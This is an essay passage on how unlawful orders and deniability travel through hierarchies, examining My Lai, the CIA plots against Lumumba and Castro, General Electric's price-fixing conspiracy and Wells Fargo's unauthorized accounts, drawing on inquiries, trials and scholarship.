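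Quinn's answer is convincing for this order. Besides the soldiers who refused to shoot, another enlisted man, Robert Maples, refused to hand over his machine gun for the killing. Darden's objection is stronger when the illegality is harder to see, such as when a soldier must judge whether a building is a legitimate target. The test survived the case, and War on the Rocks quotes a rule in the American manual for courts-martial that still refers to "a person of ordinary sense and understanding".

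### How vagueness affected the two cases

The defence of superior orders excuses only acts done in compliance with an order, so it offers little protection to a subordinate who received a vague one. If Medina told his men only to destroy the enemy, the decision to shoot prisoners was Calley's. An explicit order to shoot them would cover the act but make its illegality more obvious. The defence works best when an order clearly requires an act that looks lawful to an ordinary soldier, and neither Medina nor Calley described such an order.

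Calley testified that Medina told the company to kill every living thing, including women and children. He also claimed that Medina radioed him twice during the operation to ask what was causing the delay, and ordered him to "waste" the villagers he had detained. Medina denied both. He testified that when someone asked whether to kill women and children, he said no and told the men to use common sense and shoot back at anyone armed who tried to engage them. The Peers inquiry, however, had found no good evidence that Medina set any such limit on whom the men could kill.

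Quinn points out that we cannot tell from the verdict whom the jury believed. The jurors may have decided that Medina never gave the order, or that he gave it and Calley knew or should have known that it was illegal. In *The Defense of Superior Orders*, Calley's prosecutor, Aubrey Daniel (1973), reports that an Army review court found ample evidence to support the first conclusion, if the jurors had reached it. Calley was guilty either way, so the jurors did not need to settle what Medina had said.

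Uncertainty about Medina's orders helped him, although it had not helped Calley. To convict Medina of ordering murder, prosecutors would have had to prove what he said in a speech that his listeners remembered differently. Famous Trials suggests that he may have been vague on purpose. There is no proof of this, but the vagueness protected him either way. It also left the decision about civilians to his subordinates, as did the instruction he said he gave them, which was to use common sense.

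### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict a commander who never ordered a crime but failed to prevent or punish it. Finucane (2021), in *U.S. Recognition of a Commander's Duty to Punish War Crimes*, traces the idea back to a 1439 order by Charles VII of France, which made a captain who covered up his men's offences punishable as if he had committed them himself. The Massachusetts articles of war of 1775 had a similar rule. The difficult question is how much the commander must have known. In 1919 the American representatives on a war crimes commission in Paris insisted that a commander should be liable only if he knew of the crimes, had the power to stop them and had a duty to act.

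The best-known case is that of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they murdered and raped civilians on a large scale. An American military commission tried him in 1945 for failing to control his troops. Yamashita said he had not known of the crimes, and his lawyers argued that American attacks had cut him off from many of his units. The commission sentenced him to death, and the Supreme Court refused to intervene. As Finucane notes, the commission never set out the elements of the offence. It is therefore unclear whether the commission thought Yamashita must have known, thought he should have found out, or held him liable simply because he was in command.

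In a later case against senior German commanders, an American tribunal in Nuremberg rejected the idea that a commander is liable for everything his troops do. Another tribunal there, in the Hostage Case, held that a general in charge of occupied territory is presumed to know what happens there and must demand better reports if his are incomplete. By that standard, the mismatch between the numbers of reported dead and captured weapons at My Lai would have obliged Henderson to ask questions, even if nobody had mentioned civilians.

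Medina's prosecutors relied on command responsibility because they could not count on proving that he had ordered the killing. They argued that he had known what his company was doing and had not stopped it. The judge told the jury that command responsibility required actual knowledge and a wrongful failure to act, so being at the scene without knowing of the crimes was not enough. He left out the alternative standard in the Army's 1956 field manual, which also made a commander responsible if he *should have* known, through reports or other means, and failed to take reasonable steps.

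Medina maintained that he learned of the killings too late to prevent them. Under the manual's standard, prosecutors could have argued that hours of gunfire without reported resistance should have led him to investigate. They might have had a case even under the stricter instruction. If the Peers inquiry's times are right, his radio order to the Second Platoon to stop came at least 45 minutes before the last killings, so he knew by then that some of his men were killing villagers. He may still not have known about Calley's platoon, and the jury had to decide on the evidence presented at trial.

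The two juries therefore judged Lieutenant Calley partly by what an ordinary person would have known and Captain Medina only by what he actually knew. The law partly explains this difference. Calley's test concerned whether an order was legal, and criminal law rarely accepts ignorance of the law as an excuse. Medina's concerned what his men were doing, and ignorance of facts often does count. The difference still favoured Medina, who was further from the killing, because a superior has more opportunity to remain ignorant of the facts than a man who is present.

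If commanders are liable only for crimes they actually knew about, they have a reason not to ask questions. A "should have known" standard removes much of that reason, but under it a court may punish a careless commander for crimes he did not want. The 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court applies this standard to military commanders who had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.

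### Orders that pass through intermediaries

Ordering a crime is a separate basis for liability, and since the 1990s international tribunals have defined it in a way that fits a long chain of command. The Case Matrix Network, an online collection of international criminal law, gathers the main rulings. One came in 2000 from the United Nations tribunal that tried Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat commander, for attacks on Muslim civilians in central Bosnia in 1993. The trial judges held that an order can be explicit or implicit and need not be written. A superior does not have to give it directly to the person who commits the crime, and prosecutors can prove it from the circumstances.

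Intermediaries are responsible too. In a related case about the same campaign, the judges held that a military police commander, Vladimir Šantić, had in effect reissued his superiors' illegal orders by passing them on to his men. On this view, everyone who knowingly hands down an illegal order can be guilty of ordering the crime, and passing it on does not transfer responsibility to the next person.

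The trial judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in prison. In 2004 the appeal judges overturned most of his convictions, including those for a massacre in the village of Ahmići, and reduced the sentence to nine years. They had new evidence about who controlled the troops involved, and they thought the trial judges had set the mental requirement too low. A commander had to be aware of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order, not just some risk of it. The appeal judges kept the principle that an order can be implicit and pass through intermediaries.

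These rules came too late for My Lai, but Barker's briefing shows how they might apply. A later judgment in the Case Matrix Network's collection states that ordering requires a positive act, so omitting a rule about civilians would not count as ordering their murder. But Barker did order the attack, apparently expecting civilians to be there. A prosecutor could argue that he knew soldiers were likely to murder people they had been told were the enemy. His defence would be that he expected some civilians to die in the shelling but never imagined that infantrymen would line them up and shoot them. The requirement of a substantial likelihood would probably make that defence hard to overcome.

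### Public opinion about Calley's responsibility

Many Americans objected to Calley's conviction. To find out why, Kelman and Hamilton surveyed a national sample of about 990 adults within a few weeks of the trial. They asked whether Calley should have stood trial, and what people would do if ordered to shoot all the inhabitants of a Vietnamese village suspected of helping the enemy, including old men, women and children. According to TIME's *Malaise and My Lai*, two thirds thought most people would shoot, and respondents opposed the trial by more than five to three. Isenman reports that half said they would obey such an order themselves, so at least a sixth of the sample expected most people to shoot but did not say that they would.

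People divided mainly over whether a soldier is responsible for what he does under orders. Those who denied it said that Calley had been doing his duty, and they placed more of the blame on top superiors. Those who asserted it held that individuals answer for the consequences of their acts, but they tended to emphasize the guilt of subordinates. Kelman and Hamilton found that denial was the dominant view in the country.

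Tyler writes that education was the strongest predictor of both sets of answers. Better-educated people were less likely to say they would shoot and more likely to hold the soldier responsible, even after Kelman and Hamilton controlled for factors such as race, gender and occupation. Educated respondents may simply have known which answer sounded better, but they were less inclined than others to agree with whatever an interviewer put to them.

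In 1976 Kelman and Hamilton carried out a second survey, in the Boston area, with questions about My Lai, the Watergate scandal and other cases. This time a majority approved of the trial and said they would refuse to shoot. The survey covered only one city, so it does not show that national opinion had changed in five years. Kelman and Hamilton also used it to test their theory of three attitudes to authority. People who obeyed to stay out of trouble or out of duty were significantly more likely to deny a soldier's responsibility. People who judged orders by their own values were more likely to assert it, but that result was not statistically significant. Tyler notes that the theory explained very little of the variation in people's views, and that the surveys could not show how anyone would behave if an officer gave such an order.

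A separate Gallup telephone poll of 522 adults, reproduced by Digital History, helps explain the opposition to the verdict. Only 15% disapproved because they thought the events at My Lai were not a crime, while 56% disapproved because they thought many others shared the responsibility. Seventy percent thought Calley was a scapegoat for people above him. Gallup ran the poll in April 1971, before the trials of Medina and Henderson, whom juries acquitted later that year.

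## The CIA assassination plots: instructions left vague on purpose

The courts that tried Calley and Medina had to reconstruct a speech that nobody had written down. In 1975 a U.S. Senate committee under Frank Church had a harder task, because the officials it was investigating had avoided plain words on purpose. It heard more than 75 witnesses about alleged plots against leaders in five countries. The committee reported in *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) that American officials had started two of the plots, against Patrice Lumumba of the Congo and Fidel Castro of Cuba. President Ford's White House pressed the committee to withhold the report, according to the National Security Archive.

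The committee could not establish whether any president had approved either plot. Many of the people who could have answered were dead. The committee attributed much of the remaining confusion to plausible deniability, an arrangement that lets a superior credibly deny knowing about or approving an act. The CIA originally used it to hide the American role in covert operations. Officials then extended it to hide the decisions of the president and his senior staff.

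Subordinates kept details from their superiors so that the superiors could deny knowing them, and officials discussed operations in euphemisms. The committee pointed out that a president might convey a wish indirectly, or might miss an indirect message and never learn what the CIA was doing. These practices can therefore help a president deny what he knows or keep him ignorant, and it is difficult to tell afterwards which happened.

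### Lumumba: from strong feelings to poison

Lumumba became prime minister when the Congo gained independence from Belgium in June 1960. American officials feared that he would let the Soviet Union into central Africa. Robert Johnson, a member of the National Security Council's staff, recalled President Eisenhower saying something at a council meeting, probably on 18 August, that "came across to me as an order for the assassination of Lumumba." Johnson remembered his shock but not the president's words, and he later wondered whether he had instead heard an order for political action. His minutes for 18 August contain no order to kill anyone, but he thought he might have omitted the order or used a euphemism.

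On 25 August the Special Group, a subcommittee responsible for covert operations, discussed a plan to bring Lumumba down through a vote of no confidence. Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, said that his "associates" had "extremely strong feelings on the necessity for very straightforward action." Gray later testified that "associates" meant the president and that he had used the word to protect Eisenhower. The group agreed, in wording that neither ordered nor forbade a killing, that its planning "would not necessarily rule out 'consideration' of any particular kind of activity" that might help get rid of Lumumba.

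CIA director Allen Dulles was at the meeting. The next day he cabled the CIA station in Leopoldville, the Congolese capital, that Lumumba's removal must be "an urgent and prime objective." He authorized the station to act on its own if it had no time to consult headquarters. Lumumba was still in office, so "removal" could have meant dismissal. But Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, believed it was an indirect way of saying that the president wanted Lumumba killed.

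Bissell asked Bronson Tweedy, head of the Africa Division, to explore whether an assassination was feasible. He also asked a CIA scientist, Joseph Scheider (an alias), to prepare biological poisons for use against an unnamed African leader. Tweedy and his deputy then sent Scheider to the Congo. On 26 September, Scheider delivered the poison to Victor Hedgman (also an alias), an officer at the Leopoldville station, and told him to kill Lumumba. Hedgman had never heard of the CIA using such methods and asked who had authorized this. He remembered Scheider naming the president.

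| Transfer | What the speaker conveyed | What listeners or readers later said they had understood |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower to the National Security Council | Words that Johnson could not recall | Johnson: an order to kill, though he came to have doubts |
| Gray to the Special Group | The president's wish for "straightforward action" | The group's secretary: nothing about killing |
| Dulles to the Leopoldville station | Lumumba's "removal" as a prime objective | Bissell and Tweedy: removal by any means, including killing |
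| Bissell to Scheider | Direction from the "highest authority" | Scheider: the president had approved preparations |
| Tweedy and his deputy to Scheider | A reference to his talk with Bissell | Scheider: the approval now covered the killing itself |
| Scheider to Hedgman | That the president had authorized the killing | Hedgman: he was under instructions from the president |

The order became more exact on its way down, as at My Lai, but this one also came to be attributed to the president. Hedgman seems to have had fewer doubts about the president's decision than Johnson, who had been in the room. Hedgman relied on Scheider, and Scheider relied mainly on a phrase of Bissell's. Bissell admitted that everything he said about approval from above was inference.

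Officials passed on one limit, secrecy, at every step. Dulles wanted any aggressive action to remain covert, Tweedy cabled that concealing the American role was the main concern, and Scheider repeated this to Hedgman, who remembered it fifteen years later as a firm requirement. Secrecy protected the people giving the orders, so they had a reason to keep repeating it.

Witnesses disagreed about how far the approval went. Scheider first thought it covered only preparations and that the killing would need a separate decision. When Tweedy and his deputy sent him to the Congo, he assumed the approval now extended from planning to action. Tweedy testified that the operation was purely exploratory and that Hedgman always needed further approval. Hedgman said he would probably have asked for it. Bissell described even taking the poison to the Congo as planning, but conceded that the CIA would not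 normally send such materials unless plans for using them were well advanced.

On 15 October, headquarters sent two cables to Leopoldville that are the clearest evidence that officials kept two versions of their instructions. The first went through normal channels, where the embassy could read it, and stated that the only direct action the CIA could support was Lumumba's arrest or immobilization. The second, for Hedgman alone, told him not to be confused by the first and said that the purpose he had discussed with his colleague "remains highest priority."

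That month Bissell asked another officer, Michael Mulroney (also an alias), to go to the Congo and kill Lumumba. Mulroney refused and told Bissell's deputy, Richard Helms, so that someone would know. Helms agreed with him but did not inquire further. Mulroney did accept a mission to lure Lumumba out of United Nations protection and hand him to the Congolese authorities, who he thought would very probably execute him. According to Mulroney, Bissell still told him not to rule out an assassination. Bissell remembered asking him only to investigate or plan one.

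No one used the poison. Lumumba left UN protection in November, apparently without CIA help, and Congolese troops captured him. On 17 January 1961 the government sent him to the breakaway province of Katanga, where his enemies killed him. The committee found no evidence that the CIA took part, although Hedgman had known of a plan to hand Lumumba over to people who would probably kill him.

### Castro: an approval that outlasted the people in office

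The committee found concrete evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Castro between 1960 and 1965. In July 1960, a Cuban working with the CIA expected to meet Castro's brother Raúl, and headquarters asked the Havana station whether the man would arrange an accident for Raúl. The CIA officer who made the request avoided the word "assassinate" and spoke of neutralizing Raúl's influence. The Cuban agreed and left. The officer returned to the station to find a new cable that read "Would like to drop matter." He had no way to tell the Cuban, and Raúl was safe only because the Cuban found no opportunity to act.

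A month later the CIA turned to organized crime. Bissell asked the head of the Office of Security to find someone to kill Castro, and that office recruited Robert Maheu, a private investigator. Maheu approached John Rosselli, a gangster, who brought in Sam Giancana of Chicago and Santos Trafficante, who had contacts in Cuba. The recruiters told the Cubans that the money came from businessmen with interests on the island. The CIA did not tell the Special Group. But that October the FBI sent Bissell a report, from an untested source, that Giancana was telling friends Castro would soon be dead.

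By April 1961 the conspirators had given poison pills to a Cuban for delivery to the island. Maheu testified that the Cubans had a chance to use them but never received the signal to go ahead. He did not know who was supposed to give it.

The plot went quiet after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion that month. In November Bissell asked William Harvey, another CIA officer, to take it over. Harvey renewed contact with Rosselli in April 1962, on what he said were explicit orders from Helms, and gave him new pills. By then Kennedy had replaced Eisenhower, John McCone had replaced Dulles, and Helms had replaced Bissell. Harvey testified that the plot was "an ongoing matter which I was injected into."

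The Church Committee called this danger "floating authorization". If officials treat approval as belonging to a project, each new official can assume a predecessor obtained it. McCone's arrival as CIA director should have prompted officials to ask again, but Helms and Harvey did not brief him about the plots. On 7 May 1962 CIA officials told Attorney General Robert Kennedy that the operation with the gangsters had involved an assassination attempt. Harvey had given Rosselli the new pills about two weeks earlier.

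Harvey ended the operation in February 1963, but nobody made sure that word reached the Cubans who were supposed to carry out the killing. Rosselli stopped contacting them and never told them that the offer of $150,000 for Castro's death no longer stood.

### Why the committee could not name who gave the order

The committee thought the evidence strong enough to support a reasonable inference that Eisenhower had authorized the plot against Lumumba, but too ambiguous for a finding that he had. It did find that Dulles had authorized it. It also found the system of command so ambiguous that it was hard to be certain how high up the plots were known about or approved. Presidents may have approved them in veiled terms, in which case deniability worked as intended, or CIA officers may have inferred an approval that no president gave.

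Supporters of the first reading can point to the timing. Dulles sent his cable eight days after the August council meeting and one day after Gray conveyed the president's feelings. Bissell, who had not attended the Special Group meeting, thought the group's refusal to rule anything out had an obvious meaning. Two senior members of the council's staff said they would probably have kept an assassination order out of the minutes, so the lack of one in the minutes proves little.

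But Gray and Andrew Goodpaster, the president's two main aides for national security, testified that they knew of no such order. The president's son John attended a later council meeting at which Dulles spoke of Lumumba not yet being "disposed of". He said his father would not plot anything so nasty in front of 21 people. Bissell began his testimony by saying that he had acted on his own initiative in giving Mulroney the assignment.

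CIA officers had reason to say the order came from above, and White House aides had reason to protect the president's reputation. But Douglas Dillon, then under secretary of state, gave an account that doesn't require anyone to have lied. He thought Eisenhower might have said that they would have to do whatever was necessary to get rid of Lumumba. Dulles could have taken this as implicit authorization and not gone back to ask, because he wanted to keep the president out of such matters. This seems the most plausible account of the Lumumba plot. If it is right, Eisenhower's intention may have been unclear even at the time.

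A court can infer an order from the circumstances, but advice in one case, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, allowed this only if no other inference was reasonable. The evidence against Eisenhower would probably fail that test, because the committee listed four possible explanations for the missing order, including that he had approved only contingency planning.

The committee still held that presidents bear ultimate responsibility for what their subordinates do. *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*, a 1975 press report, reported the committee's view that a president should have known about the plots whether or not he did. The committee criticized CIA officers for not telling their superiors enough, and administration officials for not ruling assassination out, which Gray could have done in one sentence at the Special Group.

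### Five ways to give a criminal order

*You Know What to do with Them* (Richardot, 2014), whose title matches Calley's words to Meadlo, divides orders to commit crimes into five forms. The CIA plots contain an example of each. Richardot noticed that the orders in the Holocaust and other mass crimes seemed more coded than those in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, according to Pacific Standard's *What Makes Normal People Commit War Crimes?*

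| Form | Example | Effect on the executor | Effect on the superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, with a choice | Bissell asks Mulroney to kill Lumumba | Knows what he is being asked and can refuse | A witness can repeat the request |
| Partial: the aim is clear but the method is open | Scheider tells Hedgman to kill Lumumba and leaves him to choose how | Has to choose the method and answer for it | Is tied to the aim but can disown the method |
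| Vague | The Special Group declines to rule out any activity | Has to guess what is allowed | Can say that he never meant killing |
| Coded | Dulles calls for Lumumba's "removal" | Can agree to a killing without naming it | Has a harmless text to show |
| Fragmented | Bissell asks Scheider about poisons, then has him prepare one; Tweedy sends him to deliver it | Is drawn in by small steps, each harder to refuse | Can describe each step as planning |

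Whether an order is vague or coded depends partly on the listener. Bissell understood "removal" as a code, but an outsider would only find it vague. Richardot's literature review classifies orders that other researchers had already described. It does not establish how often superiors use each form, or whether vague orders lead to more killing than explicit ones.

### Why a hint can pay better than an order

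*The logic of indirect speech* (Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee, 2008) explains why people hint at things they could say openly. In its example, a driver wants to bribe a police officer but does not know whether the officer is honest. If he offers the bribe openly, a corrupt officer will let him go, but an honest one will arrest him. If he only hints, a corrupt officer will still understand, but an honest one cannot prove anything and will just write a ticket.

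A superior who wants someone killed faces a similar choice between a plain order and a hint. Suppose he values the killing at 10 and being refused and reported at −50. A willing subordinate will act on either one, so both are worth 10. An unwilling subordinate will report a plain order, making it worth −50, but he has nothing to report if he is given a hint, so the hint is worth 0. If both kinds of subordinate are equally likely, the plain order is worth −20 on average and the hint is worth 5.

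Hints sometimes fail. Suppose a willing subordinate understands the hint only four times in five, and an unwilling one exposes the superior one time in ten. The hint is then worth 8 with a willing subordinate and −5 with an unwilling one, or 1.5 on average if the two are equally likely. It is still better than a plain order unless the superior is about 96% sure that his subordinate is willing. Bissell misjudged Mulroney's willingness and spoke plainly to him.

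The subordinate also has reasons to fill in what the hint leaves out. He may earn his superior's gratitude if he guesses correctly, whereas asking whether "removal" means killing spoils the deniability and may make him look unreliable. But by guessing he takes on much of the risk, because the superior can disown him if the operation goes wrong.

This reasoning assumes that the speaker really is hinting. People who are used to veiled orders may also hear them in ordinary expressions of anger. The committee noticed that officers experienced in covert operations could take urgent words to mean killing when other officials did not. Eisenhower may have been hinting on 18 August, or his listeners may have heard a hint he did not intend because they expected one.

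### Making the president sign

Congress began to restrict deniability before the committee reported. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974 prohibited the CIA from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the president found that each one was important to national security and reported it to committees of Congress. This gave CIA officers a reason to insist on a formal decision, called a finding, because they could no longer lawfully spend money on the basis of a hint. In 1976 President Ford banned political assassination by executive order, a limit that nobody had stated in 1960.

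The amendment did not require the finding to be in writing. In November 1985, during the Iran-Contra affair, the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran without a written finding. President Reagan signed one in December to approve the shipment retroactively, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed it. In 1991 Congress required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones.

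The evidence that findings moved responsibility upward is mixed and comes from a few cases. Reagan signed another finding in January 1986, so he could not plausibly deny having approved the later arms sales. But the finding did not stop a subordinate from protecting him in the old way. Poindexter testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan that profits from the sales were going to rebels in Nicaragua, so that the president could deny knowing.

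A signed document can also mean different things to different readers. Before the September 2001 attacks, President Clinton signed several authorizations for covert action against Osama bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission reported that Clinton and his national security adviser thought it was clear that he wanted bin Laden dead, but CIA officials believed that, with one exception, they could kill bin Laden only while trying to capture him. Unlike the CIA officers in 1960, who may have read too much into a president's words, these officials seem to have read less than the president intended. The written authorization may have made them cautious, because it would protect them only if they stayed within its terms.

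## Price-fixing at General Electric and false accounts at Wells Fargo

A written instruction can also lose its force while its wording stays the same. In the 1950s, Policy 20.5 at the electrical manufacturer General Electric (GE) forbade employees to meet competitors to fix prices. Managers in several of its businesses did so anyway. Half a century later, executives at the bank Wells Fargo gave branch employees sales targets that many could not meet honestly, and some employees opened accounts that customers had never authorized.

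### The rule and the wink

Robert Paxton, who became GE's president in 1958, later told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that when he instructed his sales managers in 1948 to have no dealings with competitors, one of them, William Ginn, replied, "I didn't see you wink." A wink meant that a subordinate was free to ignore the ban, but Paxton said he had intended his instruction to be followed. Wise (2024), in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*, reports that Paxton had received such a wink himself in 1935, as a young engineer, and that his predecessor had regularly winked at Ginn.

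CIA officers had read permission to kill into harmless words such as "removal," whereas superiors at GE stated a clear prohibition and cancelled it with a wink. After years of this, managers had no easy way to tell a sincere ban from an insincere one. Ginn ran into this problem when he took over the turbine department in 1954 and told his subordinates, without winking, to obey the policy. Several of them kept fixing prices. "I didn't sell the thing to the boys well enough," he admitted later. To be believed, he would probably have had to do something that an insincere superior would avoid, such as dismissing a manager for breaking the rule. GE did dismiss managers for price-fixing, but only after their convictions.

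Other witnesses described instructions much plainer than a wink. The Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly published their testimony in *Price Fixing and Bid Rigging in the Electrical Manufacturing Industry* (1961) and a companion volume. George Burens took over GE's switchgear division, which made equipment for controlling electrical circuits, in 1951. According to Time's *Government*, he testified that a superior, Henry Van Erben, told him he could run the business only by meeting competitors and setting prices. When Burens asked about the company's policy, Van Erben said he had assured Ralph Cordiner, later GE's chairman, that unless Cordiner told him to stop, "he would never hear about it." If Burens was right, this assurance gave Cordiner plausible deniability. Cordiner denied that he had known.

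The most disputed testimony concerned Arthur Vinson, the vice president directly above Burens. Burens and three other managers swore that Vinson had lunched with them at GE's Philadelphia plant in 1958. One of them, Clarence Burke, said he had hoped to get Vinson on record by asking him in front of the others whether they should meet competitors. All four said that Vinson approved, provided that the meetings included no one below general manager. By their account, his only condition limited who would know about the crime. The CIA's insistence on secrecy in the Congo served a similar purpose.

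Vinson swore he had not been at the lunch. He produced lunch checks and appointment notes to show he had been elsewhere in that period, and the government withdrew its indictment of him. His accusers had passed lie-detector tests, but such tests are weak evidence. Another manager testified that Vinson had told him about discussing transformer prices with Westinghouse, GE's main competitor, in a Boston hotel room. Vinson replied that the man had misunderstood a social visit.

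General Electric's staff magazine, *The Monogram* (1961), dismissed most of the testimony against senior officers as inference and second-hand reports. That is a fair description of the remark about Cordiner, which Burens knew only from Van Erben, but not of the lunch, which four men claimed to have attended. However, these men had lost their jobs and had reason to want their superiors to share the blame.

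Brooks (1969) read the 1,459 pages of hearings and saw a failure of communication. Business Insider reports that he could not tell whether GE's senior executives had known about the price-fixing. But the managers whose superiors winked at them seem to have understood well enough. It was harder for a superior who meant the ban sincerely to be understood, and for outsiders to work out later what anyone had meant.

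### Who went to jail

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, reported in 1959 that different companies were submitting identical bids. Cordiner assigned one of GE's own lawyers and an outside law firm to investigate, and both reported no wrongdoing. Time's *Corporations* describes how a court in another antitrust case sent four Ohio businessmen to jail that October, which frightened some electrical executives into giving prosecutors testimony about their colleagues in return for immunity.

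In February 1961, a federal judge in Philadelphia sentenced three GE executives, including Burens and Ginn, to 30 days in jail. According to *Time*, the judge gave 21 executives in the industry suspended sentences, fined individuals between $1,000 and $12,500, and fined the 29 companies a total of $1,787,000. Geis notes in *White Collar Crime* (1967) that several of the defendants were deacons or vestrymen of their churches and that one was president of his local chamber of commerce.

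Nobody on GE's top executive committee was convicted. Paxton took leave on health grounds and never returned. According to Time, Cordiner told the senators that price-fixing was "a lazy, indolent way to do business" but refused to call it a corporate disgrace. He kept his job, and in April 1961 shareholders re-elected him to the board with 98% of the vote.

Baker and Faulkner (1993) used archival records, chiefly the Senate testimony, to reconstruct who had communicated with whom in the conspiracies over switchgear, transformers and turbines. They then estimated how a participant's contacts and management level, and the structure of his conspiracy, affected his chance of a guilty verdict. Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarizes the results. Being "in the thick of a conspiracy" raised the probability of a guilty verdict most. Belonging to a decentralized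 conspiracy and being a middle manager also raised it. Top executives were at greater risk if they took part in the turbine conspiracy, the most centralized of the three.

Orders for switchgear and transformers were fairly regular, so lower-level managers could handle much of the collusion while their superiors stayed at a distance. Turbine orders were more complex and ambiguous, and handling them required more central communication. High rank therefore protected executives mainly when they could leave the meetings to others.

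Baker and Faulkner mapped contacts from testimony, a weakness that is hard to avoid. Prosecutors also relied on what participants said about one another, so an executive who took care to have few witnesses would look marginal in the data and be hard to convict, even if he had started the conspiracy. Leslie (2022) observes that senior executives generally initiate price-fixing cartels but often depend on middle managers and salespeople to exchange prices and check that everyone complies. The people with the most contacts may therefore not be the ones who decided to fix prices.

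### From an annual goal to a daily quota

At Wells Fargo, the most damaging instructions were on record and contained nothing illegal. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors oversaw, traces them from the top of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. The division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and her head of strategic planning had ultimate responsibility for the annual sales goals, which generally required the division to sell more products, such as checking accounts and credit cards, each year. The division's leaders often knew that a sales plan was unrealistic, and they called such plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

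The division passed the goals to regions and then to branches. At every level it ranked employees against one another, and their bonuses and chances of promotion depended on the results. A daily scorecard showed employees and managers how far they were from the plan. Daily targets rose during a campaign called Jump into January. Bankers were encouraged to list friends and relatives as prospects, and they often held back December accounts to count them in January. In one Los Angeles ritual, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the branch's sales.

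The goal therefore became more specific as it passed down the hierarchy, until each banker had a number to reach that day. But it left open how bankers should reach that number when customers did not want anything. Some managers responded by encouraging their subordinates to sell unnecessary products. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, employees opened as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts.

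Wells Fargo's ban on unauthorized accounts reached the people at the end of the chain, unlike the limit that protected the pear tree. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales practice violations between January 2011 and March 2016. But managers checked sales every day, while the bank usually dealt with violations one case at a time, and a false account counted as a sale until someone discovered it. Employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses.

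The bank tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers deposited more than a trivial sum, which gave it a rough indicator of the problem. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and from 2008 onwards it was lower in January than in the average month. It does not measure fraud, because an account may be empty for innocent reasons. But it fell as the goals became harder to meet, and rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank raised the goals more slowly and paid more attention to abuses.

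Several regional leaders complained that the goals were producing accounts nobody needed. Tolstedt and her senior managers accepted such accounts as a by-product of selling and feared that stricter standards would also reduce good sales. One witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. When the bank found misconduct, it generally dismissed the employee without asking whether someone more senior had created the pressure.

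### What the directors did, and what came later

In 2015, the board's risk committee asked for the total number of dismissals. A presentation it received that May disclosed 230, but not the total. The bank had dismissed 1,327 people for such violations in 2014 alone. The directors say they first learned of the 5,300 dismissals in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney. They found that Tolstedt and her risk officer had worked to keep the number of dismissals from them, probably because the two wanted to deal with the problem in their own way.

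The board dismissed five senior executives of the Community Bank for cause, including Tolstedt and two regional leaders. John Stumpf, the chief executive, resigned in October 2016. He gave up about $41 million in unvested shares, and the board later took back about $28 million of his pay. Tolstedt lost about $66 million in shares and options. The penalties on senior leaders totaled more than $180 million, almost as much as the settlement.

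Sanctions from outside the bank took longer. In January 2020 a federal bank regulator announced that Stumpf would pay $17.5 million and accept a lifetime ban from banking. A month later the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation, and neither she nor Stumpf went to prison.

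The directors' account drew criticism because they were judging events they had taken part in. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls such investigations only nominally independent and notes that advisers to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw this one. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complains that the directors largely ignored the board's own central role. They did concede that they should have centralized risk management earlier, demanded more detailed plans and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. The objection weakens the directors' claim to have been misled more than their findings about quotas and scorecards, which also rest on the bank's records and many interviews.

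### Three explanations for ignorance at the top

GE's managers were given a rule along with hints that they could ignore it, while Wells Fargo's employees neglected the rule as they tried to meet a sales target. GE's managers also had targets to meet, although orders for turbines could vary by a factor of five over six years. In 1947 an engineer had proposed standardizing designs and building machines for stock during slow periods. GE built the new factory he had in mind but did not adopt his system. Wise argues that Cordiner's emphasis on annual profits left little patience for a lawful solution. In both companies, subordinates came to believe that they could not meet their targets without breaking the rules.

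Both companies were also decentralized. GE's department managers ran their businesses with little direction from headquarters, and executives at Wells Fargo repeated the phrase "run it like you own it." Decentralization made it easier for senior executives to say they had not known about the misconduct. Three sociologists have offered explanations for this kind of ignorance, though none developed theirs from these two cases.

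Robert Jackall interviewed managers at several American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988). He found that superiors asked for results and left their subordinates to work out how to get them. A superior could then claim a success as his own, while a failure looked like someone else's mistake, and he avoided knowledge that might make him guilty. Wells Fargo fits this pattern well, since its executives praised strong sales figures and blamed false accounts on bad employees. At GE, the pattern fits the company's public defence better than the testimony, in which Vinson and Van Erben were willing to discuss the details.

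Jack Katz, in *Concerted Ignorance* (1979), argued that members of an organization cooperate in not finding out about wrongdoing. Superiors stay out of their subordinates' territory, subordinates spare them awkward facts, and neither has to mention the arrangement. Van Erben's alleged promise to Cordiner would be an unusually explicit example. At Wells Fargo, the legal, personnel and risk departments deferred to Tolstedt even after some of their leaders recognized a serious problem. The board fits Katz's account less well, because its risk committee asked for the total and received a misleading answer, though the committee may have accepted that answer too easily.

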